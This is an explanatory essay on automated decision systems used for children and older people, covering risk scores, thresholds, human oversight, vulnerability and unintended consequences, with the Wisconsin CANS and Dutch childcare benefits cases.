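# Machine decisions about children and older people: unintended consequences and the human final say

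## What a machine decision is

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps to make, a decision about a person by applying rules or a statistical model to data. Public bodies and insurers use these systems to handle many cases quickly and uniformly. Some systems decide a case outright. Others only give a score or a suggested result to a social worker, nurse or claims reviewer, who then signs the decision.

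Child-protection agencies use risk scores to help choose which reports of abuse to investigate. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) lists the risk of future maltreatment among the things that public bodies now assess by algorithm, along with pupils' performance at school and families' eligibility for benefits. School grades became a public controversy in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual standardised them by algorithm. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Public programmes use automated decision systems to set older people's hours of home care, health and care services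 use them to rank waiting lists, and insurers use them to fix the day on which they stop paying for nursing care.

How much software the term covers depends on who defines it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for Canadian federal departments, covered any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in a version from before its June 2025 amendment. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to software that produces a score an officer sees before a decision, even if the officer makes the final decision. It doesn't apply to software that only checks whether an applicant has turned 18, provided the regulations clearly set that limit, because the software replaces no one's judgement. A formula for home-care hours may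 only add up numbers, but somebody had to judge how many points a bath is worth, and the guide includes rules that people drew up using their own judgement in the directive's scope.

### Rules and risk scores

A rule-based algorithm is a decision procedure whose steps and weights were written by people. For example, a committee might agree that an applicant who needs some help with bathing gets three points and one who needs full help gets six. The software looks up the points for each answer and adds them. Anyone with the rulebook can reproduce the total by hand.

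A statistical model gets its weights from past records. Its developers collect earlier cases and their outcomes, and a training procedure searches for the combination of details that best separates cases in which some event occurred from those in which it did not. Given a new person's details, the model produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely the event is for that person or family. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 people with a score of 0.30 go on to experience the event, but the score does not show which 30.

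A model can only learn from what somebody wrote down. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a paper with a field study of a falls-prevention project in England, describes a tool that picks out words such as "fall" from social care workers' notes. Its model then estimates the chance that a fall risk will appear in a person's notes within nine months, which is related to the chance that the person will fall but is not the same.

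People can usually follow a rule-based algorithm more easily than a complex model, and the EDPS reports that many scholars therefore prefer interpretable methods for high-stakes decisions. But an algorithm that is easy to follow can still have the wrong weights. The points a committee assigns may reflect only its members' opinions, whereas developers can test a model's predictions against what later happened.

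### One case in five steps

Mrs Dunn, an invented applicant, is 84 and lives alone. She asks her county for paid help at home, and the county uses a rule-based algorithm to decide how many hours she gets.

1. The county collects data. A nurse visits, talks with Mrs Dunn for an hour and fills in a form. Human judgement enters straight away: Mrs Dunn can wash herself on good days, and the nurse has to choose between "some help" and "full help". She ticks "some help". The form has no box for the daughter who has always done the shopping and is about to move away.
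2. The software computes a score. It adds up the points and arrives at 27. Nobody exercises judgement about Mrs Dunn at this step. The officials who wrote the weights exercised theirs years earlier, about applicants in general.
3. The software applies a threshold, which is the cut-off at which a different number begins to mean a different treatment. Thirty points or more bring 28 hours of care a week; 20 to 29 points bring 14. Mrs Dunn lands in the lower band. Had the nurse ticked "full help", three more points would have doubled her hours. Here too the human judgement lies in the past, with whoever chose the cut-off.
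4. A person sees the result. A case manager opens the file and reads "14 hours". If the county has given her the power, she can enter 20 or 28 instead. That is an override: she replaces the system's result with a different one in a particular case.
5. The decision takes effect. A letter goes out and a carer begins to come for 14 hours a week. Mrs Dunn can still appeal, and somebody may then look at her case afresh, but unless the county suspends the decision she manages on 14 hours in the meantime.

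When the fourth step works, the software is decision support, because a person makes the decision and uses the software's output as one input. If the county drops that step and sends the letter as soon as the software picks the band, Mrs Dunn receives a solely automated decision, which is one that takes effect without a person exercising judgement on the case. The law has its own tests for what counts as a "solely automated decision".

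The nurse's visit does not change this. She supplied the answers, but she may not know how much each one counts, and she has no say over the number of hours once she has handed in the form. A simple check is whether anyone could have reached a different result from the same answers, and without the fourth step no one could.

The nurse influenced the outcome, since a single tick was worth 14 hours a week. A nurse who had learned the weights could even choose her ticks to produce the result she thought fair, but only by misreporting what she saw, which is a good sign that the authority to decide lies elsewhere. The Canadian directive also distinguishes between influencing a decision and making it. For high-impact decisions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required specific points of human intervention during the process and, separately, a human to make the final decision.

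Real processes are often harder to divide into steps than Mrs Dunn's. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, examine decisions that pass through several stages, some manual and some automated, which can affect people in different ways. The English falls project ran into this difficulty. Team members kept reminding one another that a call-centre worker, not the tool, decided each person's care after a telephone assessment. A colleague who dealt with data privacy thought that passing a person's name to the call centre was already a decision. On that view, the software has done much of the deciding before any human picks up the telephone. A person whose name never reaches the list gets no call from the programme.

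### False alarms and missed cases

When a model predicts an event, people can later count its mistakes. Suppose Mrs Dunn's county also scores 1,000 older residents on their risk of a serious fall in the coming year and sends a physiotherapist to everyone above a threshold. Without any intervention, 100 of the 1,000 residents would fall.

With the threshold at 0.5, the software flags 80 people, of whom 40 would have fallen. The other 40, who would not have fallen, are false alarms, or false positives. The software misses another 60 people who would fall, and these are missed cases, or false negatives. If the county lowers the threshold to 0.2, the software flags 250 people and catches 75 of the 100 who would fall. Missed cases drop to 25, and false alarms rise to 175. The model is no better. The county has traded missed cases for false alarms, and it cannot determine from any statistic whether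 reaching 35 more people at risk is worth 135 more needless visits.

That depends on how much harm each mistake does and to whom. A needless visit from a physiotherapist takes up an afternoon. If the system were instead flagging families for suspected child abuse, officials would question 175 families about their children because of false alarms, and the 25 missed cases would be children left with someone who harms them. The EDPS draws a similar contrast between a bank that blocks a genuine payment and a clinic that overlooks a breast cancer, and suggests that reviewers may need instructions about which error to watch for.

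Mrs Dunn's hours of care fit this scheme less well, because no later event will show that 14 was wrong and 20 right. The EDPS says that when reviewers can't check the software's result against a clear correct answer, they need criteria for what counts as a good decision.

An override can also correct a mistake only if somebody looks at the case. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* considered two checks on the falls tool. A practitioner could read the notes of everyone on the list and confirm or reject each name, or staff could filter out people who had died or moved into a care home. Both checks catch false alarms, but neither finds a person whom the tool wrongly left off the list. To find that person, somebody would have had to go through the records of thousands of people with low scores.

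### Where the human stands

Specialists usually describe human involvement by a person's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces results. A human in the loop approves each case before anything happens. A human on the loop watches the system work and steps in when something looks wrong. In the third position, a person only sets the policy and reviews overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "over the loop", while AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* calls a similar role "human-in-command", a label also used in the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI on the European Commission's website. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) instead follows an older scheme whose third term is "out of the loop", for systems such as collision detection that act too fast for anyone to intervene.

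Because the labels shift, it helps to ask what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this question. If a human is in the loop, the process yields no decision without her contribution. If she is on the loop, the process runs by itself, but she can redirect it. In Mrs Dunn's county, the case manager is in the loop if the letter waits for her approval, and on the loop if it goes out at midnight unless she stops it. The director of the care programme, who chose the 30-point threshold and reads the quarterly figures, holds the third position. He can change the bands for every future applicant without knowing about Mrs Dunn's case.

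Each of the three positions has a weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approving every case gives the strongest control but is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. People who monitor a system become less vigilant over time, and those who review only aggregate results learn late about harm to an individual. The same work recommends combining all three, with case-by-case approval for high-value decisions and for vulnerable people, who include many of the children and older people whose cases these systems handle.

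In a human final decision, a person has the authority to settle the case, whatever the system's output. The case manager at the gate has this authority only if she may enter a different number. At the switch she has it in principle, but she uses it only in the files she opens. We can infer little from her position alone about whether she has thought about Mrs Dunn. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, and they argue that a well-prepared person at the switch may protect people better than one at the gate who clicks "approve" on everything. Their example of a system and a person each assessing a case is a judge who receives a score for the risk of reoffending and weighs it against her own reading of the case and the law.

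Meaningful human involvement requires someone with the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result than the machine's. The usual obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different choice. If the case manager enters 14 hours mainly because the screen shows 14, the EDPS would regard the process as in effect automated, even though her name is on the letter.

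## Why children and older people are singled out

If a case manager copies the number on her screen, the applicant is the next person who could catch a mistake. Mrs Dunn would have to read the letter, suspect that 14 hours is wrong, find out how to appeal and do it before the deadline. Many adults can do this with some effort, but a four-year-old can't, and an 84-year-old who is ill or confused may not be able to. Policy documents usually describe this difference by calling children and older people "vulnerable", but the word needs a definition before it can support any claim about what institutions owe them.

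### What vulnerability means

*Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reports that vulnerability is usually defined as being at increased risk of harm "and/or" having less capacity to protect oneself from it. If either condition is enough, a fit firefighter is vulnerable because her job is dangerous, and a man who can't swim is vulnerable even when he is far from water. Schroeder and Gefenas therefore require both danger from outside and an inability to protect oneself.

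For decision systems, this means that a person is especially vulnerable if a wrong decision would hurt her more than it would hurt most people and she is less able than most to find the error and have it corrected. Vulnerability therefore depends on the decision. Mrs Dunn may be especially vulnerable to a mistake in her hours of care but no more vulnerable than her neighbour to a mistake in a parking fine.

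Philosophers and lawyers disagree about where vulnerability comes from and whom it obliges. Goodin's *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985) starts from the strong duties that almost everyone accepts towards family, friends and clients. The traditional explanation is that people take on these duties voluntarily, as they do when they make a promise. That explanation fits parents poorly because people generally don't choose their children as they choose friends or business associates, as the blog post *Parental Responsibility* points out in discussing Goodin. Goodin argues instead that the duty comes from the other person's vulnerability. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a post on the same blog, gives his rule that we have special responsibilities to protect others' interests to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to or dependent on our choices.

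On this view, the county owes Mrs Dunn a careful decision because she depends on the result, even if nobody promised her anything. The officials who wrote the weights years ago share that responsibility, although they will never meet her. The account leaves out some of what people ordinarily mean by vulnerability, such as exposure to earthquakes, which nobody chooses. This hardly matters here, because people chose every rule and threshold in a decision system.

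Goodin uses the argument to defend the welfare state, which he thinks can meet the criteria for morally acceptable dependency when more individual forms of help cannot. A particular programme may still fail to meet them. If no one at the county can explain or change a formula's result, Mrs Dunn may be no better off than someone who relies on a moody relative.

Fineman (2021), in *Universality, Vulnerability, and Collective Responsibility*, rejects the phrase "vulnerable populations" altogether. Fineman, a legal theorist at Emory University, had argued since *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) that vulnerability is universal and constant, because every human body can be hurt and changes, for better as well as worse. But dependency varies. An infant needs constant care, while an adult may need it only when injured or ill. Nobody is born with the ability to cope and recover, which Fineman calls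 resilience. Families, schools and hospitals supply the resources that make it possible.

Part of her complaint is about the people the label leaves out. Lawmakers write rules for an imagined ordinary person, an independent adult who knows and pursues his rights, and treat children as an exception. Setting the exceptions aside makes the independent adult look typical. Fineman saw a similar effect in the Covid-19 pandemic, when officials named one vulnerable group after another and people outside those groups could feel free to ignore the advice on distancing and masks. Mrs Dunn's county could write its letters and appeal forms for someone who is tired, unwell and alone, since any applicant may be in that state one day.

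Such a broad view of vulnerability gives little help with priorities. Rogers and colleagues describe a worry in research ethics that calling nearly everyone vulnerable makes the word meaningless and weakens the response to particular needs. Fineman does allow distinct remedies for specific harms, and in *Beyond Identities* (2012) she accepts that each individual experiences vulnerability differently. But a county with three reviewers and a thousand files still has to decide which files to review first.

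Luna (2014), a bioethicist in Argentina, thinks that labelling a whole population as vulnerable is of limited use. In *‘Vulnerability’, an Interesting Concept for Public Health*, she describes vulnerability as a set of layers and applies the idea to older people in middle-income countries of Latin America. In a passage quoted in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, she writes that a person can acquire layers and lose them one by one. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* summarises her model, describing each layer as a disposition that raises the risk of harm in a particular context but needs an event to trigger it. Layers can also cascade, with one making others worse.

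Mrs Dunn has several layers of vulnerability. She lives alone, she can't always wash herself, and the daughter who would have questioned the county's letter is about to move away. None of this has harmed her yet, but the letter granting 14 hours of care could trigger harm. On a bad day with no carer, she might try to bathe alone, fall, and stop going out, and then fewer people would notice that she needs more help. A neighbour who read her post and telephoned the county would remove one layer, and the letter would do less damage.

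A form about bathing and dressing misses most of these layers. Sanchini, Sala and Gastmans (2022), in *The concept of vulnerability in aged care*, reviewed 38 ethical works on vulnerability and frailty in later life and found six dimensions: physical, psychological, relational, moral, existential, and a broad one for social, political and economic conditions. The daughter's move belongs to the relational dimension, and the county's form had no box for it.

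### The argument for special care

The case for taking extra care over machine decisions about children and older people rests on four claims of fact and one moral claim.

1. Children and older people often depend on someone else to notice an error and contest it.
2. Nobody can make good a lost year of childhood or a delay in care near the end of life.
3. Their needs change quickly, so the data behind a decision go stale.
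4. The decision often concerns basic safety or care.
5. An institution should take more care over a decision when its errors do more harm and are harder to correct.

Goodin's principle supports the moral claim, because people depend more heavily on an institution's choice when nobody corrects its errors about them. The factual claims also reinforce one another, because the harm from a system's errors is roughly the share of wrong decisions multiplied by how long each error lasts and the harm it does per month.

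Suppose a county gets five decisions wrong among 100 people with stable needs and corrects each one after a month. That adds up to five months of wrong care. Among 100 people whose needs change quickly, outdated data might make ten decisions wrong. If these people must also wait for someone else to notice, and each correction takes six months, the total is 60 months. The error rate has doubled, but the time spent on wrong care is 12 times as long. Each month can also do more harm, because going without help to wash is worse than going without a bus pass.

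These figures are invented, and so are the following three people, whose circumstances make the claims harder to defend. Mr Hale is a healthy 80-year-old, a retired tax inspector who enjoys making appeals. Amira is 17 and understands official letters better than her father does. Daniel is 40 and poor, and has a progressive muscle disease.

Young children depend on others to contest an error in an automated decision. The campaign group 5Rights, in *Children's Rights and AI Oversight* (2021), points out that such decisions can affect children who never use the system, for example when software allocates welfare funding. The people affected often can't see the choices built into such a system, and 5Rights considers this particularly true of children.

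Amira would spot the error, but the agency may write to her father and expect him to lodge the appeal. From her 18th birthday she can lodge it herself, though she understands no more than she did the day before. Her dependence comes from the rules, so the agency could reduce it by sending her a copy of the letter and accepting her complaint.

Mr Hale does not depend on anyone in this way. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* (Langmann, 2022) cites a survey in which about 45 per cent of people aged 75 or over in the EU had limitations in coping with everyday life. More than half did not, and someone who has trouble with stairs can still write a letter. The claim of dependence therefore holds for older people only with the word "often".

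**Lost time.** Nobody can get lost time back at any age, but there is good reason to think that losing it does more harm near the start and end of life. A 30-year-old who wrongly loses a training grant can often train the following year. A two-year-old who has spent six months in danger because an agency overlooked her has spent a quarter of her life that way, during a period of rapid development. For an older woman with two years left to live, six months without proper care is a quarter of her remaining life.

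Mr Hale's competence only partly protects him. If he falls ill and the county refuses him care, he will probably win his appeal, but perhaps eight months later. He could then be reimbursed for a private carer, but if he could not afford one, no payment would undo the months he spent unable to wash safely.

The needs of children and older people can change quickly. A toddler's developmental assessment can be out of date within months. The pace varies much more among older people. Langmann emphasises that ageing isn't linear and that people of the same age differ greatly in health. A year-old file may still describe Mr Hale accurately, while another person's is out of date because they have since had a stroke.

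People's needs can also decrease. A nurse who assesses a patient the week after a hip operation may record needs that have largely disappeared a few months later, and the county would then provide care that the patient no longer wants while somebody else waits. The claim therefore supports reassessing people promptly, without assuming that they have declined.

One reason for singling out children and older people is that decisions about them can concern basic safety or care. This reason depends more on the decision than on the person. When a school uses software to sort pupils into reading groups, a mistake seldom threatens anyone's safety, and a teacher can move a child the following week. A system that selects families for investigation deserves more caution, even though it may affect the same children.

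All of these points apply to Daniel. A support worker reads his post, he will not regain the strength he loses while he waits for physiotherapy, his condition changes from month to month, and the county is deciding whether someone will help him out of bed. Under this argument, he has the same claim to special care as Mrs Dunn and a stronger one than Mr Hale.

The argument for singling out children and older people rests on their circumstances, and age is only an indicator of those. It is a convenient one for institutions, which have everyone's date of birth on file but seldom know who reads a person's post. Langmann accepts that age is easy to obtain but considers it a poor direct guide to a person's health. Like any threshold, a rule that gives extra protection to everyone under 18 or over 75 covers some people who don't need it, such as Mr Hale, and misses some who do, such as Daniel.

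Overlooking Daniel is the more serious mistake, because he may lose his mobility, while an unnecessary second look at Mr Hale's file takes an hour of somebody's time. An institution can reasonably treat age as one reason to look more closely, but it should never make age a condition for doing so. As an indicator, age is seldom wrong for young children, because practically all of them depend on adults, but it is wrong so often for older people that the institution needs to ask about their actual circumstances.

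### Objections to the label

Langmann argues that calling older people vulnerable as a group is closely tied to ageism and encourages well-meant overprotection. Quebec's public health institute (INSPQ) warns in *The use of the concept of vulnerability in public health* that the label can give people an identity that does not match their experience, and may lead to stigma and discrimination. The label can also defeat the protection it was meant to bring. Older adults already face a stereotype of incompetence, according to *Can Physical, Psychological, and Social Vulnerabilities Predict Ageism?* If Mrs Dunn's file carries a "vulnerable" flag, a reviewer may mistake her well-founded complaint for confusion.

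Langmann discusses the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie's concept for this kind of harm, pathogenic vulnerability. It can arise when an action meant to reduce someone's vulnerability makes it worse. A hospital patient already depends on the staff, and if they or her relatives decide on her treatment without her, even out of kindness, she has less control than before. A county would also leave Mrs Dunn with less control if, to spare her worry, it wrote only to her daughter.

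The objection is sound against group labels, but Luna's layers largely answer it. A reviewer who reads that "nobody at home can read this letter to her" knows what to do, and the note does not imply that Mrs Dunn is incompetent. Once the county arranges for someone to read it to her, staff can delete the note. In discussing Luna, *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* similarly distinguishes people who are vulnerable by nature from people made vulnerable by particular conditions.

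However, recording circumstances is harder than ticking a box. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* describes how researchers working in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam set out to recruit people who were more vulnerable in the pandemic. When they asked local informants, they often got a list of groups, which they recognised could miss people.

Which groups are listed as vulnerable also depends on who writes the list. *Navigating Artificial Intelligence from a Human Rights Lens* (Ramírez Sánchez, Bhatia and Firmino Pinto, 2023) defines groups in vulnerable situations partly by age, but its examples include children and women, not older people. Women and children make up more than half of humanity, so the list is very broad, yet it leaves out Mrs Dunn's age group.

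Langmann argues that older adults become a vulnerable group mainly because of ageism. This is more convincing as an explanation of why they struggle to appeal decisions than of the difficulties caused by illness. Poor eyesight stops a person from contesting a decision only if the county insists on small print, which it could quickly change. But even in a society free of prejudice, someone with advanced dementia would still need another person to notice the error.

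A further objection is that protection can shut people out of things that would help them, as has long happened in research. The *Belmont Report*, a set of American principles from 1979 for research on human beings, singled out certain groups as vulnerable and in need of protection. Rogers and colleagues describe how children, pregnant women, people with mental illnesses and older people can be kept out of studies for their own protection, which leaves doctors with too little information about treatments for these groups. Langmann gives the recent example of Covid-19 vaccine trials, which under-represented older adults even though they stood to gain most from a vaccine.

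Decision systems could repeat the mistake. If Mrs Dunn's county removed everyone over 80 from its falls model, the model would raise no false alarms about them, but no physiotherapist would visit them. The county would also collect even less data on the very old. It would be better to keep them in the system and protect them from its errors, for instance by having a person review the case before anyone loses hours of care. Exempting a group makes sense only if the system harms them more than the alternative, which may be a long queue for an overworked official.

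### Where the two groups differ

A parent normally speaks for a young child. This works well in most disputes with an institution because parent and child want the same thing. In child protection they may want different things, and the consequences depend on which kind of error the system makes.

If a model wrongly gives a safe family a high risk score, the parents have good reason to contest it, and the child usually benefits if they succeed. But when the model gives a low score to a family in which the father beats his son, the father has no reason to complain, and the son may be too young to do so. An appeal procedure that only parents can use will therefore correct some false alarms but not the missed cases of abuse.

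The child therefore needs someone other than a parent who can raise the alarm, such as a teacher who knows him and may notice something the risk score missed. *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children* (2019) argues more generally that we should reduce children's dependency as far as their interests allow, because it carries significant risks. It adds that lasting relationships with other caring adults need not weaken the love between parent and child.

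An older person's spokesman may also have his own interests. A son who expects to inherit the house may be content with 14 hours of paid care if the alternative is selling it. But Mrs Dunn can normally choose who speaks for her, contradict him and dismiss him, whereas a child can't dismiss a parent.

She can do so because the law presumes that adults have legal capacity, which includes the power to make binding decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to assume that a person has the capacity to make a decision unless someone establishes otherwise, and age alone is not enough to do that. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. Mrs Dunn might be unable to manage a complicated investment but still be able to say whether she wants a stranger to bathe her.

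Officials have more room to overrule a child for her own protection than to overrule an older person. A social worker who overrules a six-year-old's wish to stay in a dangerous home may be doing what her job requires. A case manager who puts Mrs Dunn in a nursing home against her will wrongs her, even if he is right that she would be safer there. Children should gain authority over their own lives as they mature, so Amira's opinion should count for far more than a toddler's. An older person starts with full authority, and anyone who wants to take over a decision has to justify it.

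International law also treats the groups differently. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and most countries are parties to it, though the United States is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* explains that the convention makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning the child. It also gives children who can form their own views the right to express them and to have them given weight according to their age and maturity. The convention gives people who write rules for decision systems an agreed text to start from. 5Rights notes that UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, drew on it in its draft guidance on AI.

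Older people have no equivalent treaty. In April 2025 the UN Human Rights Council decided to set up a working group of governments to draft a binding one. Until states agree on a text and ratify it, older people have to rely on general human rights treaties. Those with disabilities can also invoke the 2006 disability convention, which applies equally at any age.

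## How decision rules produce results nobody intended

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", an essay on why plans have results planners did not expect. He concentrated on organised action because organisations usually write down their purpose and procedure, so observers can compare the plan with what happened. This approach suits decision systems well because officials must fix every question, weight and cut-off before the software can run.

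Merton listed several causes of unintended consequences. People act on too little knowledge, or they make an error, such as assuming that a method will work because it has worked before. They may want one result so badly that they ignore the others, or their values may commit them to an action regardless of its consequences. A public prediction can also change people's behaviour so that it no longer comes true. A county that draws up a formula for home care could run into the first three causes at once if it has no data on people who never applied, reuses weights from when its residents were younger, and wants a shorter waiting list by April.

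"Unintended" and "unanticipated" mean different things, although Merton used them as synonyms in his later work and most social scientists have followed him. Doctors, for example, expect the known side effects of the drugs they prescribe but do not intend them. An unintended consequence of a decision system is any effect that was not part of its purpose, whether or not someone could have foreseen it.

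Some of these effects surprise everyone. Officials foresee and dislike others, but go ahead because they expect the benefits to be larger. Mrs Dunn's county would be doing this if it lowered the threshold of its falls model and accepted more needless visits. Sometimes officials foresee an effect and keep quiet about it. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh writes that Chinese officials knew the one-child policy might lead some parents to abandon or kill baby girls, and that the government kept scholars from studying the question.

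### A budget inside a formula

Leaving a budget limit unstated is far less serious, and officials can easily hide one in a formula. Suppose Mrs Dunn's county can pay for 500 care packages and has 1,000 applicants, with 300 in a high-need band, 400 in a middle band and 300 in a low band. It serves the high band first. That leaves 200 packages for the middle band, where each person has a 50 per cent chance, and none for the low band. If 40 more people with high needs apply, only 160 packages remain for the middle band and the chance falls to 40 per cent, although nobody in that band needs less help than before. A refused applicant reads in her letter that her needs do not qualify, but the county refused her because it ran out of money.

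Moon and Guha (2026) analyse this kind of ranking mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*. Each extra person in a higher band lowers the chance of everyone in the band where the money runs out. The drop equals one divided by the size of that band, or a quarter of a percentage point in the county's case. As an alternative, they examine giving every band a fixed share of the budget. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the original 1,000 applicants would have chances of about 83, 38 and 33 per cent. The county would no longer shut out the low band, but 50 people with high needs would go without.

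A ranking can also favour people its designers never thought about. Moon and Guha used October 2024 figures on people in the homeless shelters of a large North American city to work out what would happen if families came before single adults in the queue for permanent housing. With homes for only 5 per cent of the shelter population, about 5.5 per cent of refugees would get one, against 4.4 per cent of everyone else. The rule does not mention refugees, but they were more often in the shelters as families. An official may find a gap of about one percentage point tolerable, while other people in the shelters may notice that refugees, as a group, are about a quarter more likely than they are to get a home.

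Calling such a result "unintended" can protect the people who chose it. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on the political uses of the phrase, argues that it serves to dismiss ethical and political concerns about technology. That criticism is fair when the effect comes from a budget limit, because somebody at the county knew there was money for only 500 packages. One way to check whether officials foresaw a loss is to ask whether they estimated, before the system started, how many people would get less. It is much harder to find someone who knew when the harm came from several choices that each looked reasonable.

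### How a reasonable rule goes wrong

Unintended results can start with the choice of what to predict. A child-protection agency wants to know whether a child will come to harm, but much abuse leaves no record. The agency does have records of what officials did, so developers train a model to predict later official action instead, as they did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A recorded event that stands in for the thing people care about is called a proxy outcome.

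Suppose 10 in every 100 children come to harm in each of two neighbourhoods. In the first neighbourhood, families depend on public clinics and benefits offices, whose staff report what they see, and officials record eight in every ten cases. In the second, families see private doctors, and officials record four in every ten. A model trained on these records will estimate that children in the first neighbourhood are twice as likely to come to harm. Its developers can test it against the next year's records and find it accurate, because the same offices produce those records in the same way.

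The inputs to a score can have a similar fault. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) discusses WARM, an American risk assessment in which two of the strongest predictors of maltreatment were the parents' cooperation with the agency and the caregiver's stress. Caseworkers scored both without asking the parents. A mother who argued with a rude caseworker could therefore receive a higher risk score than one who stayed polite.

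**Thresholds.** Even when a score measures the right thing, a cut-off can turn a small error into a large loss. In Mrs Dunn's county, 30 points bring 28 hours of care a week and 29 points bring 14. Suppose an applicant's true need is exactly 30 points, and nurses are as likely to score people too low as too high. Leaving aside cases where the score is exactly right, she has an even chance of scoring below 30 and getting 14 hours a week instead of 28 for the next year.

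The size of the error doesn't change her odds, but it does affect how many other people are at risk. If nurses' scores follow a bell curve around the true score, with about two-thirds of them within three points of it, someone whose true need is 33 has a 16 per cent chance of being placed in the lower band, and someone at 36 has a 2 per cent chance. If the county sent three nurses and averaged their scores, it would protect the person at 33 quite well, but the applicant on the line would still face even odds.

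A sliding scale would help her more. If every point between 20 and 30 added 1.4 hours, a three-point error would reduce her care by about four hours instead of 14. But every error on that part of the scale would then change somebody's care a little, whereas most errors under the bands change nothing. For people who depend on the care to wash and eat, many small losses are usually easier to bear than a few large ones. Real cases of this problem include the funding bands in Australian home care and the cuts to home-care hours in Arkansas.

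**Old decisions as new data.** Suppose an agency can make 100 home visits a year across two districts with identical families, and finds a problem in one of every ten homes it visits. Last year it made 60 visits in the north, where its office is, and 40 in the south, so it found six problems in the north and four in the south. If it divides next year's visits in proportion to the problems it found, the north will get 60 visits again, and the difference will persist as long as the agency uses this method. If it instead sends everyone to the district with the most problems, it will record no new problems in the south.

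The agency could break the loop by choosing some families at random, and would then learn that the districts are alike. A falls programme could do this easily. In child protection, it would mean investigating parents nobody suspects, which many people would rightly resent.

Older people's records can mislead in the same way. If the county later trains a model on the hours of care that people received, Mrs Dunn's record will make it look as if 14 hours were enough for a woman of 84, even though the file doesn't show whether they were.

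### A children's assessment that set foster parents' pay

In a two-year field study at a child-welfare agency in Wisconsin, Saxena and Guha saw what can happen when officials repurpose a tool and the staff adapt to it. Saxena observed 80 team meetings and then interviewed 20 supervisors, caseworkers, data specialists and other staff. The agency is a private non-profit under contract to the state and must use certain tools the state prescribes.

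One of these tools is the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), a 104-item questionnaire that caseworkers complete with information from foster parents. Its designers meant it to give everyone involved a shared description of the child to help them plan the child's care. Policymakers later used the score to decide which mental-health services the child gets, which of five levels of foster home the child goes to, and how much the state pays the foster parents. They expected this to make spending fairer. Each use seems sensible, since a child with greater needs requires better-trained carers, who should earn more.

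But Wisconsin did not have enough good foster homes, and staff considered the basic rate too low. A foster family that could not manage on the money might give the child up, and each further move makes it harder for a child to form lasting relationships. Caseworkers knew that a worse mental health assessment would bring the foster family more money, so they exaggerated the child's difficulties so that the family could keep the child. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to do this without attracting attention.

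Because the exaggerated scores also determined services, children went to therapy they didn't need, and an underfunded system paid for it. The agency's data specialists described several cases in which the pay rose repeatedly, although policymakers had expected costs to fall as children got better.

A shortage of places could also lead staff to lower scores. A child with severe needs might belong in a residential care centre, but these centres had few openings, so staff altered the scores and placed the child in a group home or foster home that was poorly equipped to care for them. Subtracting a few points from every score could not correct the records, because some scores overstated a child's needs and others understated them.

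The rule also cut foster parents' pay when they helped a child recover, which nobody at the state would have proposed. The agency repeats the assessment every six months and pays less if the child has calmed down. One supervisor said that foster parents who took children to activities and gave them a normal social life were getting half the rate of others who put in no effort.

Staff sometimes raised scores to meet a child's real needs, so calling all of this cheating would be too simple. Some foster parents did run their homes like a business and demand the same 1,500 dollars for a new child that they had received for the last one. But one permanency consultant, whose job is to find children a lasting home, described a child who became seriously ill every year around the holidays, so that a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. The CANS covers only behaviour in the past 30 days,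 so staff raised the scores in advance. This made the form less accurate about November but a better guide to what the family would need in December. A programme director denied that staff were gaming the tool at all. She saw CANS as policy, and said staff had always interpreted policy to make it work for people.

Saxena and Guha studied one agency and deliberately interviewed experienced staff. Their account shows convincingly how the distortion arose, but they did not count altered scores, so it can't show how many children had a false assessment. The agency's experience suggests that how the tool was used mattered at least as much as its questions. The agency also had its own scoring tool, 7ei, which tracks a child's progress in seven areas, such as relationships and the ability to cope with things that trigger distress. Staff liked 7ei, which did not set anyone's pay, and they did not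 describe manipulating it. However, the agency had also trained them in the ideas behind 7ei and given them time to discuss the scores together, and a study of this kind can't separate the effects of these advantages.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents pay for childcare and the state refunds part of the cost, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. Between 2005 and 2019 the tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and demanded back everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

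The benefits law had no hardship clause, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court agreed that the law required full repayment. About 8,000 parents lost their whole allowance over a small mistake such as a missing signature or an unreported change in income. The rule worked as an all-or-nothing threshold, so a parent with one error in the paperwork could owe as much as a parent who had invented the childcare.

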